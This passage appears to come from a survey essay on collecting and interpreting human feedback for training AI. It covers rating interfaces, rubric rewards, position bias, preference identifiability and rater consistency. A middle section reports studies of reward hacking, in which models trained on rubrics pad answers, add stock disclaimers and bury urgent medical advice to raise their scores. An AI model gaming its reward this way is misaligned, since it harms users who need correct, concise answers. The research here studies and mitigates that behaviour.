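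Confidence scores did not identify which labels people would dispute. On average, the models' stated confidence differed by 5 to 10 points from how often they agreed with their own other labels, and by 11 to 22 points from how often they agreed with people. Asking for confidence also changed the labels, raising the share marked as offensive language by 2.3 points.

The study covered two subjective labels and kept the wording of the definitions constant. Labels with clear right answers may vary less, and changing the wording could add more variation.

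### What each form lets a person say

Forms also differ in the kind of answer they accept. Suppose someone reads three summaries of a news article and thinks two are equally good and the third is worse. The number of answers they could give depends on the form.

| Form | Possible answers | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 3 | How the other two compare |
| Rank all three, no ties | 6 | That two are equally good |
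| Rank all three, ties allowed | 13 | How large the differences are |
| The same, with "I don't know" for any summary | 26 | How large the differences are |
| Rate each from 1 to 5 | 125 | Differences smaller than one step |

Only the form with an "I don't know" option can record that the reader couldn't judge one of the summaries. On the other forms, the reader has to guess or, on the rating scale, pick the ambiguous middle rating.

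Ratings allow the most answers here, and unlike rankings they can record that all three summaries are bad. But a rating only has a clear meaning if people use the scale consistently. One person's 4 may be another's 3, and someone who gave the first summary of the day a 4 may want to lower it after seeing better ones. Rankings avoid this problem because people only compare the summaries in front of them. However, rankings take longer than a single choice, and a strict ranking forces people to invent an order for summaries they consider equal.

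### Six interfaces compared

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which Ou and colleagues wrote in 2022 and released in 2026, tested such forms in use. Its 360 participants helped a system either summarize news articles or adjust the colors of photos. In each round, the system showed one or more results, the person gave feedback, and an algorithm used it to choose the next results. A task ended when the person was satisfied or after 20 rounds.

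Each participant used one of six interfaces:

- a slider for rating one result
- a choice between two results, with ties allowed
- a slider for each of several results
- a ranking of several results without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking in which people placed results in labeled slots from "terrible" to "excellent", so that the gaps between results also counted

All six had an "I don't know" option.

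| What the researchers expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two would beat rating one | People needed fewer rounds in both tasks |
| Rating several would beat rating one | People needed fewer rounds but were not significantly more satisfied |
| Ranking several with ties would beat choosing between two | Each round took longer, and the results on satisfaction were unclear |
| Ranking with ties would beat both rating several and ranking without ties | No significant difference in satisfaction or number of rounds |
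| Labeled slots would beat the pairwise choice and the other multi-result interfaces | Mostly no significant difference in satisfaction |

Ou and colleagues recommend the labeled slots, partly because the algorithm estimated that people valued the results more highly. Their tables support this for photos. For summaries, the estimates in the tables are higher for the choice between two, but Ou and colleagues write the opposite in the text. The text and tables also conflict on whether people summarizing articles were more satisfied with a ranking or with a choice between two.

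The estimated values are a weak basis for comparing the interfaces, because the algorithm inferred them from the feedback each interface collected. More independent measures, such as a summary's overlap with one written by a person or a photo's change in brightness, hardly differed between interfaces. Of 50 comparisons between the labeled slots and another interface, four were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three.

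The interface had a clearer effect on how people expressed themselves. In the summary task, people who had to rank without ties used "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could enter ties. Many of them probably meant that two summaries were equally good and had no other way to say so. A learning algorithm that interpreted these answers literally would treat these people as unable to judge the summaries. The difference in "I don't know" answers was smaller for photos and not statistically significant.

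The experiment cannot show how much a learner gains from ties and "I don't know" answers, because the algorithms for pairwise choices and rankings discarded those answers. The sliders and rankings also used different algorithms, so differences between those groups may not come from the interface alone.

### Scores from a list of criteria

A *rubric* breaks one overall judgment into a list of criteria. A grader, now often a language model, checks each criterion, and the score is a weighted sum. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

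$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Unlike a thumbs-down, a rubric records which criteria an answer failed. People can read the criteria, object to a criterion's weight, and regrade every old answer after changing it. When two graders disagree, they can find the criterion on which they differ.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores to train language models on medical and scientific questions. A stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. On a health benchmark, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on direct ratings from 1 to 10. That benchmark also grades with rubrics, which may favor models trained on them, but the method outperformed training on direct ratings by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test as well.

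Rubrics also made the graders more reliable. Gunjal and colleagues asked language models of several sizes to score both an answer that a health practitioner had approved and a deliberately worsened copy of it. With a rubric, every model scored the approved answer higher more often, and the smallest models improved most.

According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers now use rubrics for tasks with no checkable answer. They also use them alongside automatic checks of correctness, where the rubric can assess the reasoning as well as the final answer.

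The method's weakness is that a criterion missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, as if its weight were zero. The score therefore does not show whether the author forgot the criterion or nobody cares about it.

Suppose someone wants a two-sentence answer about removing red wine from a wool rug, and the rubric has three criteria: the answer gives a method that is safe for wool (weight 5), advises testing a hidden corner (3), and warns against hot water (2). A two-sentence answer that gives the method and the warning but not the test scores 7 out of 10, while a two-page answer that includes all three scores 10.

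If the rubric had also included "no longer than two sentences" with a weight of 4, the short answer would have scored 11 out of 14 (79%) and the long one 10 out of 14 (71%). Any weight above 3 reverses the original order. More grading with the original rubric would not reveal the problem, because people who wanted a short answer would give the same scores as people who didn't mind the length.

The omission does no harm as long as all the answers are equally short. A developer could therefore test the rubric on existing answers, find that it agrees well with people's judgments, and discover the omission only after training a model to score highly on the rubric.

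Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, used for every question, worked worse than lists written for each question, because it missed what particular questions required. In their best method, the grader read the criteria and then gave one overall score instead of using the weighted sum. This partly remedies the problem, because the grader can penalize a fault that the list omits, but nobody can see how much weight the grader gave each criterion.

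*LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for people who use language models as judges, includes questions about what the criteria miss and whose values they embed. Someone who writes criteria before seeing any answers will find it hard to say what the criteria miss.

### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to write criteria and grade a language model's outputs. For each of 100 tweets, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things and describe each in a sentence, without including hashtags. EvalGen suggested criteria, which participants could edit, and asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on individual outputs.

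Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output. Five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected an output if any extracted name was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

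Another participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to decide whether a rule against hashtags covered those cases. The participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

People may change their criteria because they discover something they had wanted all along. For example, someone may not think to ask for a short answer about a rug until they see a two-page one. The revised list is then closer to their intent than the original. But people may also adjust their standards to what the model can do. The participants who relaxed "all" to "most" could have been clarifying what they meant or settling for less.

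*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people added and refined criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of how much of this was real drift and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs. A developer would need to know this before reusing the criteria, because criteria that people lowered to suit a weak model will be too lenient for a stronger one.

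Some of the grades were artifacts of the tool. One participant twice gave a thumbs-down to be consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't think the output was bad. Three found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind while giving each output a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Participants who thought of a new criterion while grading couldn't add it until they had finished the process and started again.

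The study was small, and its participants, all experienced with language models, had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because the changes depended on the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. Their evidence shows that writing the list of criteria first is risky, but not how often people would still be revising it after several days.

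### Training on an incomplete list

A person grading with an incomplete rubric can notice what is missing and add it, but a model in training receives only the score, and training strengthens whatever raises it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a model can score well without giving better answers. The grader may credit criteria that the answer does not meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important.

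To measure grading errors, researchers trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors included giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion and accepting a claim that the answer only implied.

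A better grader therefore fixed much of this problem, but it could not make up for criteria missing from the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong grader. When the three stronger models judged the answers using the rubrics, they preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%.

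| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated or misleading. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can therefore meet a criterion about consulting a doctor by adding a standard disclaimer to every answer.

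The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a different balance of criteria. The final judgments also came from language models. A separate check found that the models agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but it did not test the models' overall preferences.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. In its experiments, training a small model on medical rubrics raised the model's score on a benchmark's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer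 should not bury its advice to seek care in a long text.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the rubric score changed. Rewording alone raised the score by about 1 point. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test had almost no effect (+0.3), because the rubric had no criterion against it.

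When a rubric adds up weighted criteria, a model can make up for missing an emergency by meeting several easier criteria. Suppose the rubric for an urgent case has three equally weighted criteria: sending the patient to hospital, asking their age and mentioning fluids. An answer that meets only the last two earns two-thirds of the credit. If the rubric gives credit only when an answer meets all three, the same answer earns nothing.

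Grouping the criteria in this way, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it, so length alone was not the problem. Grouping prevents a model from trading one listed criterion against another within a group, but it has no effect on faults that nobody listed. The full method therefore adds a condition to each group that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum, but this was still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

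The damage did not extend to writing tasks, where judges who saw no rubric preferred the model trained on the weighted sum in nearly every comparison. Rubrics seem riskiest where many minor points can obscure one important decision.

Several recent methods try to close such gaps. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training begins, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, which makes any one criterion harder to exploit but cannot add missing criteria. *RubricCraft* (2026) keeps the grader fixed and audits the criteria.

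A developer can also keep the list and learn the missing part from overall comparisons. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) did this for robots in *Residual Reward Models*. They started with a reward function available before training, such as a hand-written sum of distances to an object and a goal, and trained a second function on preferences between clips of behavior. The robot learned from the total of the two. In the rug example, someone who prefers the short answer to the long one shows that the listed score is wrong by at least 3 points, even if they never mention length.

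In simulation, robots trained this way learned faster than robots trained on preferences alone. But in the main experiments, a program generated the preferences from the task's true reward, so they left out nothing that mattered. The correction also had a fixed maximum size, which limits how large an omission it can fix.

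## Tests that tell an artifact from a preference

The methods that separated intent from error in earlier examples all used something beyond the feedback, such as calibration tasks in which researchers set the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone cannot separate the two.

### Why behavior fits too many explanations

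Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the person's wants into actions and includes their skills, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the *policy* π, which is what the person does in each situation, and has to find the pair of p and R for which p(R) = π. When the person gives feedback through a device, the planner must also include the device's distortions.

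Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy. For example, someone who takes the train to work every day may like trains, or may dislike them and be bad at acting on that preference.

Watching people in more environments does not help here, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. It does narrow down what people want when they choose perfectly. Whatever the learner does, its loss is at least half the worst possible in that environment under some reward function that fits the behavior.

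A learner that prefers the simplest explanation may still choose an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, a planner and a reward function, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They show that three absurd explanations are very simple by this measure.

| What the person wants | How the person acts |
|---|---|
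| Nothing, since every action has a reward of 0 | Does what they do, whatever the rewards |
| Exactly what they do, with a reward of 1 for each action they take and 0 for the rest | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anything but what they do, with a reward of −1 for each action they take and 0 for the rest | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Each of these three pairs needs only a description of the behavior and a few extra lines of code. No pair can be much shorter, because any pair that explains the behavior must contain enough information to reproduce it.

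The learner also cannot distinguish the true explanation from its opposite. If you put a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner, the behavior stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. A person who usually gets what they want therefore looks the same as a person who wants the opposite and usually fails to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why this seems to happen more with chocolate than with wine. Even if this conjecture is false, the problem of the opposite explanation remains. Both results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

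### Assumptions that break the tie

To choose among the explanations, a learner needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and no amount of observation can supply them.

They give the example of Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. If Alice calls, there are two possible explanations. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he will. Someone who could read Alice's thought process might see whether she was calculating the odds or judging Bob's confidence, but would still need to know which parts of the process represented what.

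Most methods in this field make such an assumption implicitly. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people pick the better option more often than the worse one, which rules out the possibility that they favor the worse one. Reddy and colleagues assumed that the people playing Lunar Lander were trying to land.

Detecting an interface artifact often requires only the modest assumption that people do not care about some feature of the screen. For example, hardly anyone wants a chatbot's answer because it appeared on the left. If a developer accepts this, moving the answer to the right changes the interface but not what people want, so any change in the clicks must come from the interface.

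### Swapping the two answers

In the earlier example of a constant push, one answer was better by 0.3 and the push was 0.5. Suppose the push always favors the first position, and a developer shows the pair in both orders. An answer's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between its probability of being chosen and the alternative's. With β at 1, the better answer's log-odds equal the gap plus the push when it is shown first, and the gap minus the push when it is shown second.

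| | Better answer first | Better answer second |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of choosing it | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Share of people who choose it | 69% | 45% |

The average of the two log-odds is the preference, and half their difference is the push:

$$\frac{0.8 + (-0.2)}{2} = 0.3 \qquad \frac{0.8 - (-0.2)}{2} = 0.5$$

With both orders, extra data improves the estimate of the gap, which it could not do with a single layout. The standard error is about 0.15 with 100 comparisons in each order and about 0.05 with 1,000 in each. Measuring the push as well adds little to the standard error, since 200 comparisons on a screen with no push would give 0.14.

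The developer has to store the position along with the click. If they randomize the order but pool the results, the better answer wins 57% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.28. This is close to the true gap, but with a push of 2 the pooled gap would be only 0.13. Pooling keeps the better answer ahead but understates its lead, more so on screens with a stronger push.

Comparing two arbitrary layouts reveals less than swapping the order of a pair. The experiments with tweet-labeling layouts and the comparisons of robot rigs showed that the channel affected the feedback, but not which version to believe. The two orders of a pair are mirror images, so there is good reason to expect them to bias answers by the same amount in opposite directions, and the developer doesn't need to know which order is "right".

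### When the swap fails

The calculation depends on three conditions. The first is that people want the same thing whichever answer they read first. This could fail if reading one answer changes what a person needs from the other. For example, a one-line summary of a tax rule may satisfy someone who has just read a full explanation but seem useless to someone who reads the summary first.

The push from being first must also be the same size for both answers. Suppose a short answer is better by 0.3 in log-odds, but people tend to stop reading after a long one, so being first adds 0.1 to the short answer and 0.9 to the long one. The log-odds of the short answer are then 0.4 when it is first and −0.6 when it is second, and their average, −0.1, has the wrong sign. Two measurements cannot determine three unknowns (the gap and two pushes), so the developer would need other evidence, such as how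 long people spent on each answer.

Finally, the order must not depend on the answers or the people. If a product always puts its best guess first, the developer sees only the 0.8. A gap of 0.3 with a push of 0.5 would produce that number, and so would a gap of 0.8 with no push, or a gap of −0.2 with a push of 1.

A swap, like a comparison of two robot rigs, misses any limitation that both versions share, such as having no button for "both answers are wrong".

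Many features are harder than position to classify as artifacts or preferences. A developer could show the same answer with and without bold headings, and might find that the headings attract more clicks. But headings can make an answer easier to use, so people may really want them. The experiment measures the effect of the headings, but deciding whether that effect is an artifact requires a judgment about what people value, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too.

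### Defaults and unnoticed options in economics

Economists have a similar problem when a form comes with a box already ticked. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) studies "frames", features that influence a choice without affecting what people want. Its method focuses on people who would choose the same option under either frame.

Suppose one labeler in three always clicks the first answer without reading, and 60% of the others prefer answer A. A then gets 73% of clicks when it is first and 40% when it is second. If position can only push people toward the first answer, the 40% who pick A in second place must prefer it, and so must the 27% who pick B in second place. A's share of these two groups is 40 / (40 + 27), or 60%, which matches the preference among labelers who don't click automatically.

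Averaging the log-odds would give 57.5%, but that method assumes the artifact pushed everyone mildly, and here a minority ignored the answers. The right correction therefore depends on how the artifact arises. Neither method shows what the careless third would prefer if they read the answers. A's overall support could be anywhere from 40%, if none of them would choose it, to 73%, if all of them would.

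Abaluck and Adams (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, study options that people never noticed, as with the peanut shopper. In standard models, where shoppers consider every option, the effects of price are symmetric. Raising the price of the flashy pack by a dollar sends as many buyers to the plain pack as a dollar increase on the plain pack sends to the flashy one. This symmetry breaks if some shoppers buy the flashy pack out of habit and look around only when it gets more expensive, because they react to its price but ignore the price of the plain pack. Abaluck and Adams show that the size of the asymmetry can be used to estimate how many people were considering the alternatives.

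This approach is attractive because it doesn't require asking shoppers what they noticed. But it needs something like a price, which varies independently of what people notice and affects the value of each option in a known way. Most feedback forms don't include anything like that.

### Clicks on search results

The position problem is stronger in search engines, since people rarely look far down a list. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) explains that the log records only clicks, not whether a user looked at a result or found it relevant.

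Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, model a click as two events in a row. The user looks at the result in position r with probability p_r, which depends only on the position, and then decides whether to click:

$$P(\text{click}) = p_r \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{looked})$$

Position multiplies the click rate here, whereas in the previous example it added to the log-odds. To measure this effect, the search engine swaps the top result with the one in position r for some searches. The result is the same in both positions, so the ratio of its two click rates shows how much less often people look at position r than at the top. If a result gets clicks in 30% of searches at the top and 6% in fifth place, people look at fifth place one-fifth as often. The learner then counts each click there as five clicks.

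In simulations, a learner with these weights kept improving as it received more clicks, and approached the performance of one trained on complete relevance ratings. A learner that ignored position soon stopped improving, even with five times as much data. With very little data, the learner that ignored position did better, because a few heavily weighted clicks can dominate the weighted learner's results. Overestimating how often people look at low positions did little harm, but underestimating it could seriously hurt performance.

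Joachims and colleagues also tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with a random one from the first 21 positions, and found that people looked at the least-viewed position about 12% as often as the first. They then trained two ranking systems on 21 days of ordinary clicks, one with the weights and one without. To compare the systems, they mixed both sets of results into a single list and counted which set got more clicks. The weighted system won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102.

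This is good evidence that a short experiment can correct a much larger body of ordinary data. But the model assumes that position affects only whether people look at a result. If users also click the top result because they trust the search engine's ranking, a click there is weaker evidence about the result than the model assumes. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias and say the model can be extended to include it.

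### How much swapping is enough

Companies often try to avoid experiments by fitting position and relevance together from ordinary clicks. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyzed when this can work. They studied a common model that has the same form as the swap example:

$$P(\text{click}) = \sigma(\theta_k + \gamma_d)$$

Here θ_k is the effect of position k and γ_d is the relevance of document d to the search. If each document only ever appears in one position, adding any amount to a position's effect and subtracting it from the relevance of every document shown there does not change the predicted clicks. Collecting more clicks with the same placements would therefore not separate the effect of position from relevance.

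Swapping documents between positions solves this, even if not every document appears in every position. If one document has appeared in positions 1 and 2, and another in positions 2 and 3, the data link all three positions. Building on an earlier proof, Hager and colleagues show that the model is identifiable, apart from a constant added to every score, as long as such links connect all the positions. A chat product that always shows its new model on the right and its old one on the left has no such links.

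Similar documents can sometimes take the place of swaps. If two nearly identical pages appear in different positions, a model that has to give them similar relevance scores can attribute a difference in their clicks to position. In simulations based on data from Bing, models that predicted relevance from document features recovered the position effects even when the rankings never changed. Models with a separate score for each document needed swaps to recover them.

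The simulated users in those tests behaved exactly as the model assumed. When Hager and colleagues gave the model the wrong form, or hid features that the ranking system had used, its estimates were wrong even with fully random rankings. Randomization makes a correct model identifiable but doesn't fix errors in the model itself. The estimates were worse when a good ranking system had chosen the positions. Giving more weight to documents in positions where they rarely appeared removed some of this extra error, but not the error from the wrong model.

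### Anchor signals

Not every signal can be swapped. For example, a social network's operators can't randomly assign which posts a user replies to. But if they are willing to assume what one signal means, they can use it to interpret the others.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) call this signal an *anchor* in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They worked with notifications on Twitter, where users could click, reply, share, or press "See less often". They assumed that nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value.

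As a simplified example, suppose users press "See less often" on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If the press rate is 0.5% among notifications that received a reply, then users didn't value a quarter of those notifications (0.5 / 2). If the press rate is 1.2% among notifications that users clicked, they didn't value 60% of them (1.2 / 2). A reply is therefore much better evidence of value than a click.

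The result depends on the 2% figure, because presses of any feedback button give only the product of two rates, and the anchor method needs someone to supply one of them. If the true figure were 1%, the calculation would give 120% as the share of clicked notifications that had no value. The developer can at least tell from an impossible result like this that an assumption is wrong.

In the full method, Milli and colleagues make three assumptions about the anchor:

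- Its press rate differs between valued and unvalued notifications, whatever else the user did.
- Pressing it doesn't cause any of the other recorded behavior.
- Once someone has pressed it, the actions that led up to the press add no further information about value.

They proved that these assumptions identify the probability of value given everything a user did, if the developer also knows how common value is and how often the actions leading up to a press accompany value. To estimate the second quantity, they compared notifications sent at random with those chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. These are strong assumptions, and Milli and colleagues call this step a heuristic that needs care.

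The first models gave implausible results. One treated every behavior as independent once value was known, and most of its estimates were negative. Another accounted for actions that the interface required, such as opening a notification before replying. It estimated a 32% probability that a user valued a notification they had clicked, down from a starting probability of 50%, which would mean that clicking was a sign of dislike.

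This was because people often opened a notification to find out what it was before pressing "See less often". Twitter did not require them to open it first, so the researchers had left that link out of the model. When they added a link from clicking and opening to the anchor, the estimate rose to 65% for clicks and was 93% for replies. In the new model, a long session in the app was also strong evidence of value if the user had entered through the notification (91%), but weaker evidence if they had clicked it while already in the app (64%).

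These estimates are sensible, but Milli and colleagues knew roughly what they expected and revised the model until its estimates matched. They checked only this internal consistency, and did not compare the estimates with survey answers or test whether recommendations based on them left users better off.

The choice of anchor matters too. Milli and colleagues rejected the "favorite" button because people also used it to bookmark a post or end a conversation, much as Meta AI's users pressed a heart to say goodbye. "See less often" seems safer, though someone might press it on an interesting notification because they get too many notifications overall. An anchor also can't recover something users had no way to express. Milli and colleagues doubt that a measure of value could be built from clicks alone.

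### Asking the same person twice

The tests so far compare groups. Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing individual answers, because an average cannot show whether the person who gave a particular answer had an opinion. They sort answers into four types.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | What they would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a form that demanded an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
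| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot, which depends on what the person happened to notice | Ask better questions and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the measuring process, such as confusion about the task | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may not be firm yet | Use it for training |

Their third type overlaps with interface artifacts but is broader, since it also covers raters who weren't paying attention.

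To tell the types apart, Ghafouri and colleagues ask what should be the same question more than once. If a person's answer changes when an identical item is repeated later, that suggests a non-attitude. If it changes when the item is reworded, that suggests a constructed preference. If it changes when the order of two answers is reversed, the person may be saving effort. Contradictory answers to different items about the same value suggest that the person has no settled position.

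These checks miss consistent errors. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "kind", will pass all of them, and so will everyone who uses a form that always lacks the same option.

Repeat tests are also bad at detecting weak preferences. With a gap of 0.3 and β at 1, a person picks the better answer 57% of the time and makes the same choice on two independent occasions 51% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 8,000 repeated pairs, while about 180 single choices would show that one answer is ahead. Low self-agreement is therefore poor evidence that a person has no preference.

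### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets, PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

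Some of these score differences may reflect real differences between the items. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical answers from the chatbot, so in the other 71 pairs, people were scoring different texts. In four of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. The inconsistency rate also depends on which items count as similar. In a robustness check on a much larger set of PRISM pairs, 55% were inconsistent.

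The clearest cases are the 44 in PRISM where a person gave different scores to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. The scores were 35 points apart on average. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which the researchers took as a sign that there was no preference to measure. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. An answer that only repeated the user's question received 47 and then 1 from the same person, who presumably hadn't read it properly the first time.

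The 44 cases are too few to show how common each type is, and Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because they were inconsistent. The sorting also depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because of how they defined the category. But a person might have scored a greeting relative to other answers they had just seen, in which case the rating scale caused the inconsistency. The researchers acknowledge that their categories are interpretations and that the same pattern of scores can have different causes.

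### What filtering changes

Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The paper's appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The paper does not explain how these counts produce the 18.6%.

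This analysis's measure of consistency is also less direct than asking the same question twice. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones on the same theme may therefore look inconsistent, and filtering could remove some of the most careful raters. The raters it scored as less consistent also tended to see less harm, so removing them made the verdicts stricter.

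Ghafouri and colleagues show that the choice of raters affects the labels, but they leave open whether filtering or reweighting would produce a better reward model. To show that the filtered labels are closer to what people want, someone would have to test them against a separate measure, such as what the same people say when given more time and a better explanation of the task.

For a basic version of the check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which gives only a rough estimate of that person's consistency. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time, the standard error with 20 repeats is 9 percentage points.

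### Would a richer noise model be enough?

Some researchers may reply that none of this needs new categories. A reward model can already include a reliability parameter for each rater and an effect for each item, and it could include more parameters if the errors had more structure.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that the four types call for different actions. Answers with no opinion behind them should be dropped, but those that depend on the wording still provide information about that wording. A model that treats both as noise of different sizes misses this difference. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms skewed toward lower harm ratings, which a standard noise model handles badly.

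The point about direction is the weaker of the two, because a confusion matrix can represent errors that lean one way, and a model with a position term recovers the position bias in the swap example exactly. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest weighting each rater's answers by a reliability score, which is an ordinary part of a noise model.

Their argument is stronger as a point about data. The term for position works only if the developer has shown the answers in both orders, and a model can't separate a passing mood from a lasting opinion using only one answer per person. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wording or timestamps that their checks require. Adding parameters to a model trained on those more widely used datasets would only create more ways to fit the same clicks.

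## Redesigning the interface and combining channels

Sometimes a developer can remove an interface limitation instead of correcting for it afterwards. If people keep using a control for a purpose its designer didn't intend, they may need a separate control for it.

### Advice given through a reward button

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) built a video game to observe how people reward and punish a learning robot. Standard reinforcement learning treats a reward as an evaluation of what the learner has just done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that players, who had no other way to give advice, also used rewards to guide what the simulated robot did next.

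Suppose the robot has just put a spoon in the wrong place and is turning toward a bowl. A player who wants it to pick up the bowl gives a reward. The algorithm applies the reward to the robot's last action, misplacing the spoon, so the robot becomes more likely to do that again.

When Thomaz and Breazeal gave players a separate way to guide the robot, its learning improved significantly on several measures in a second user study. About 200 people took part in later studies with modified versions of the game. A button for encouragement had a similar effect, since people who had one were less inclined to use the reward control to cheer the robot on.

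A guidance control can help by giving the learner advice it did not have before and by leaving the reward button with fewer meanings. The overall improvement doesn't show how much each contributed. The redesign also depended on watching people first. Earlier systems had assumed that rewards from people are compatible with the rewards that standard algorithms expect, and Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in *Teachable robots*, present their work as a test of that assumption.

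### Two ways to judge a clip

People can also use the right control but answer a different question from the one the algorithm assumes. Someone who compares two clips of a robot might judge what happened in each clip or how sensibly the robot acted, and a click doesn't record which.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare two models of this choice. In the *partial return* model, people prefer the clip that contains more reward. In the *regret* model, they prefer the clip whose decisions fall less far short of the best ones. The regret of a clip is

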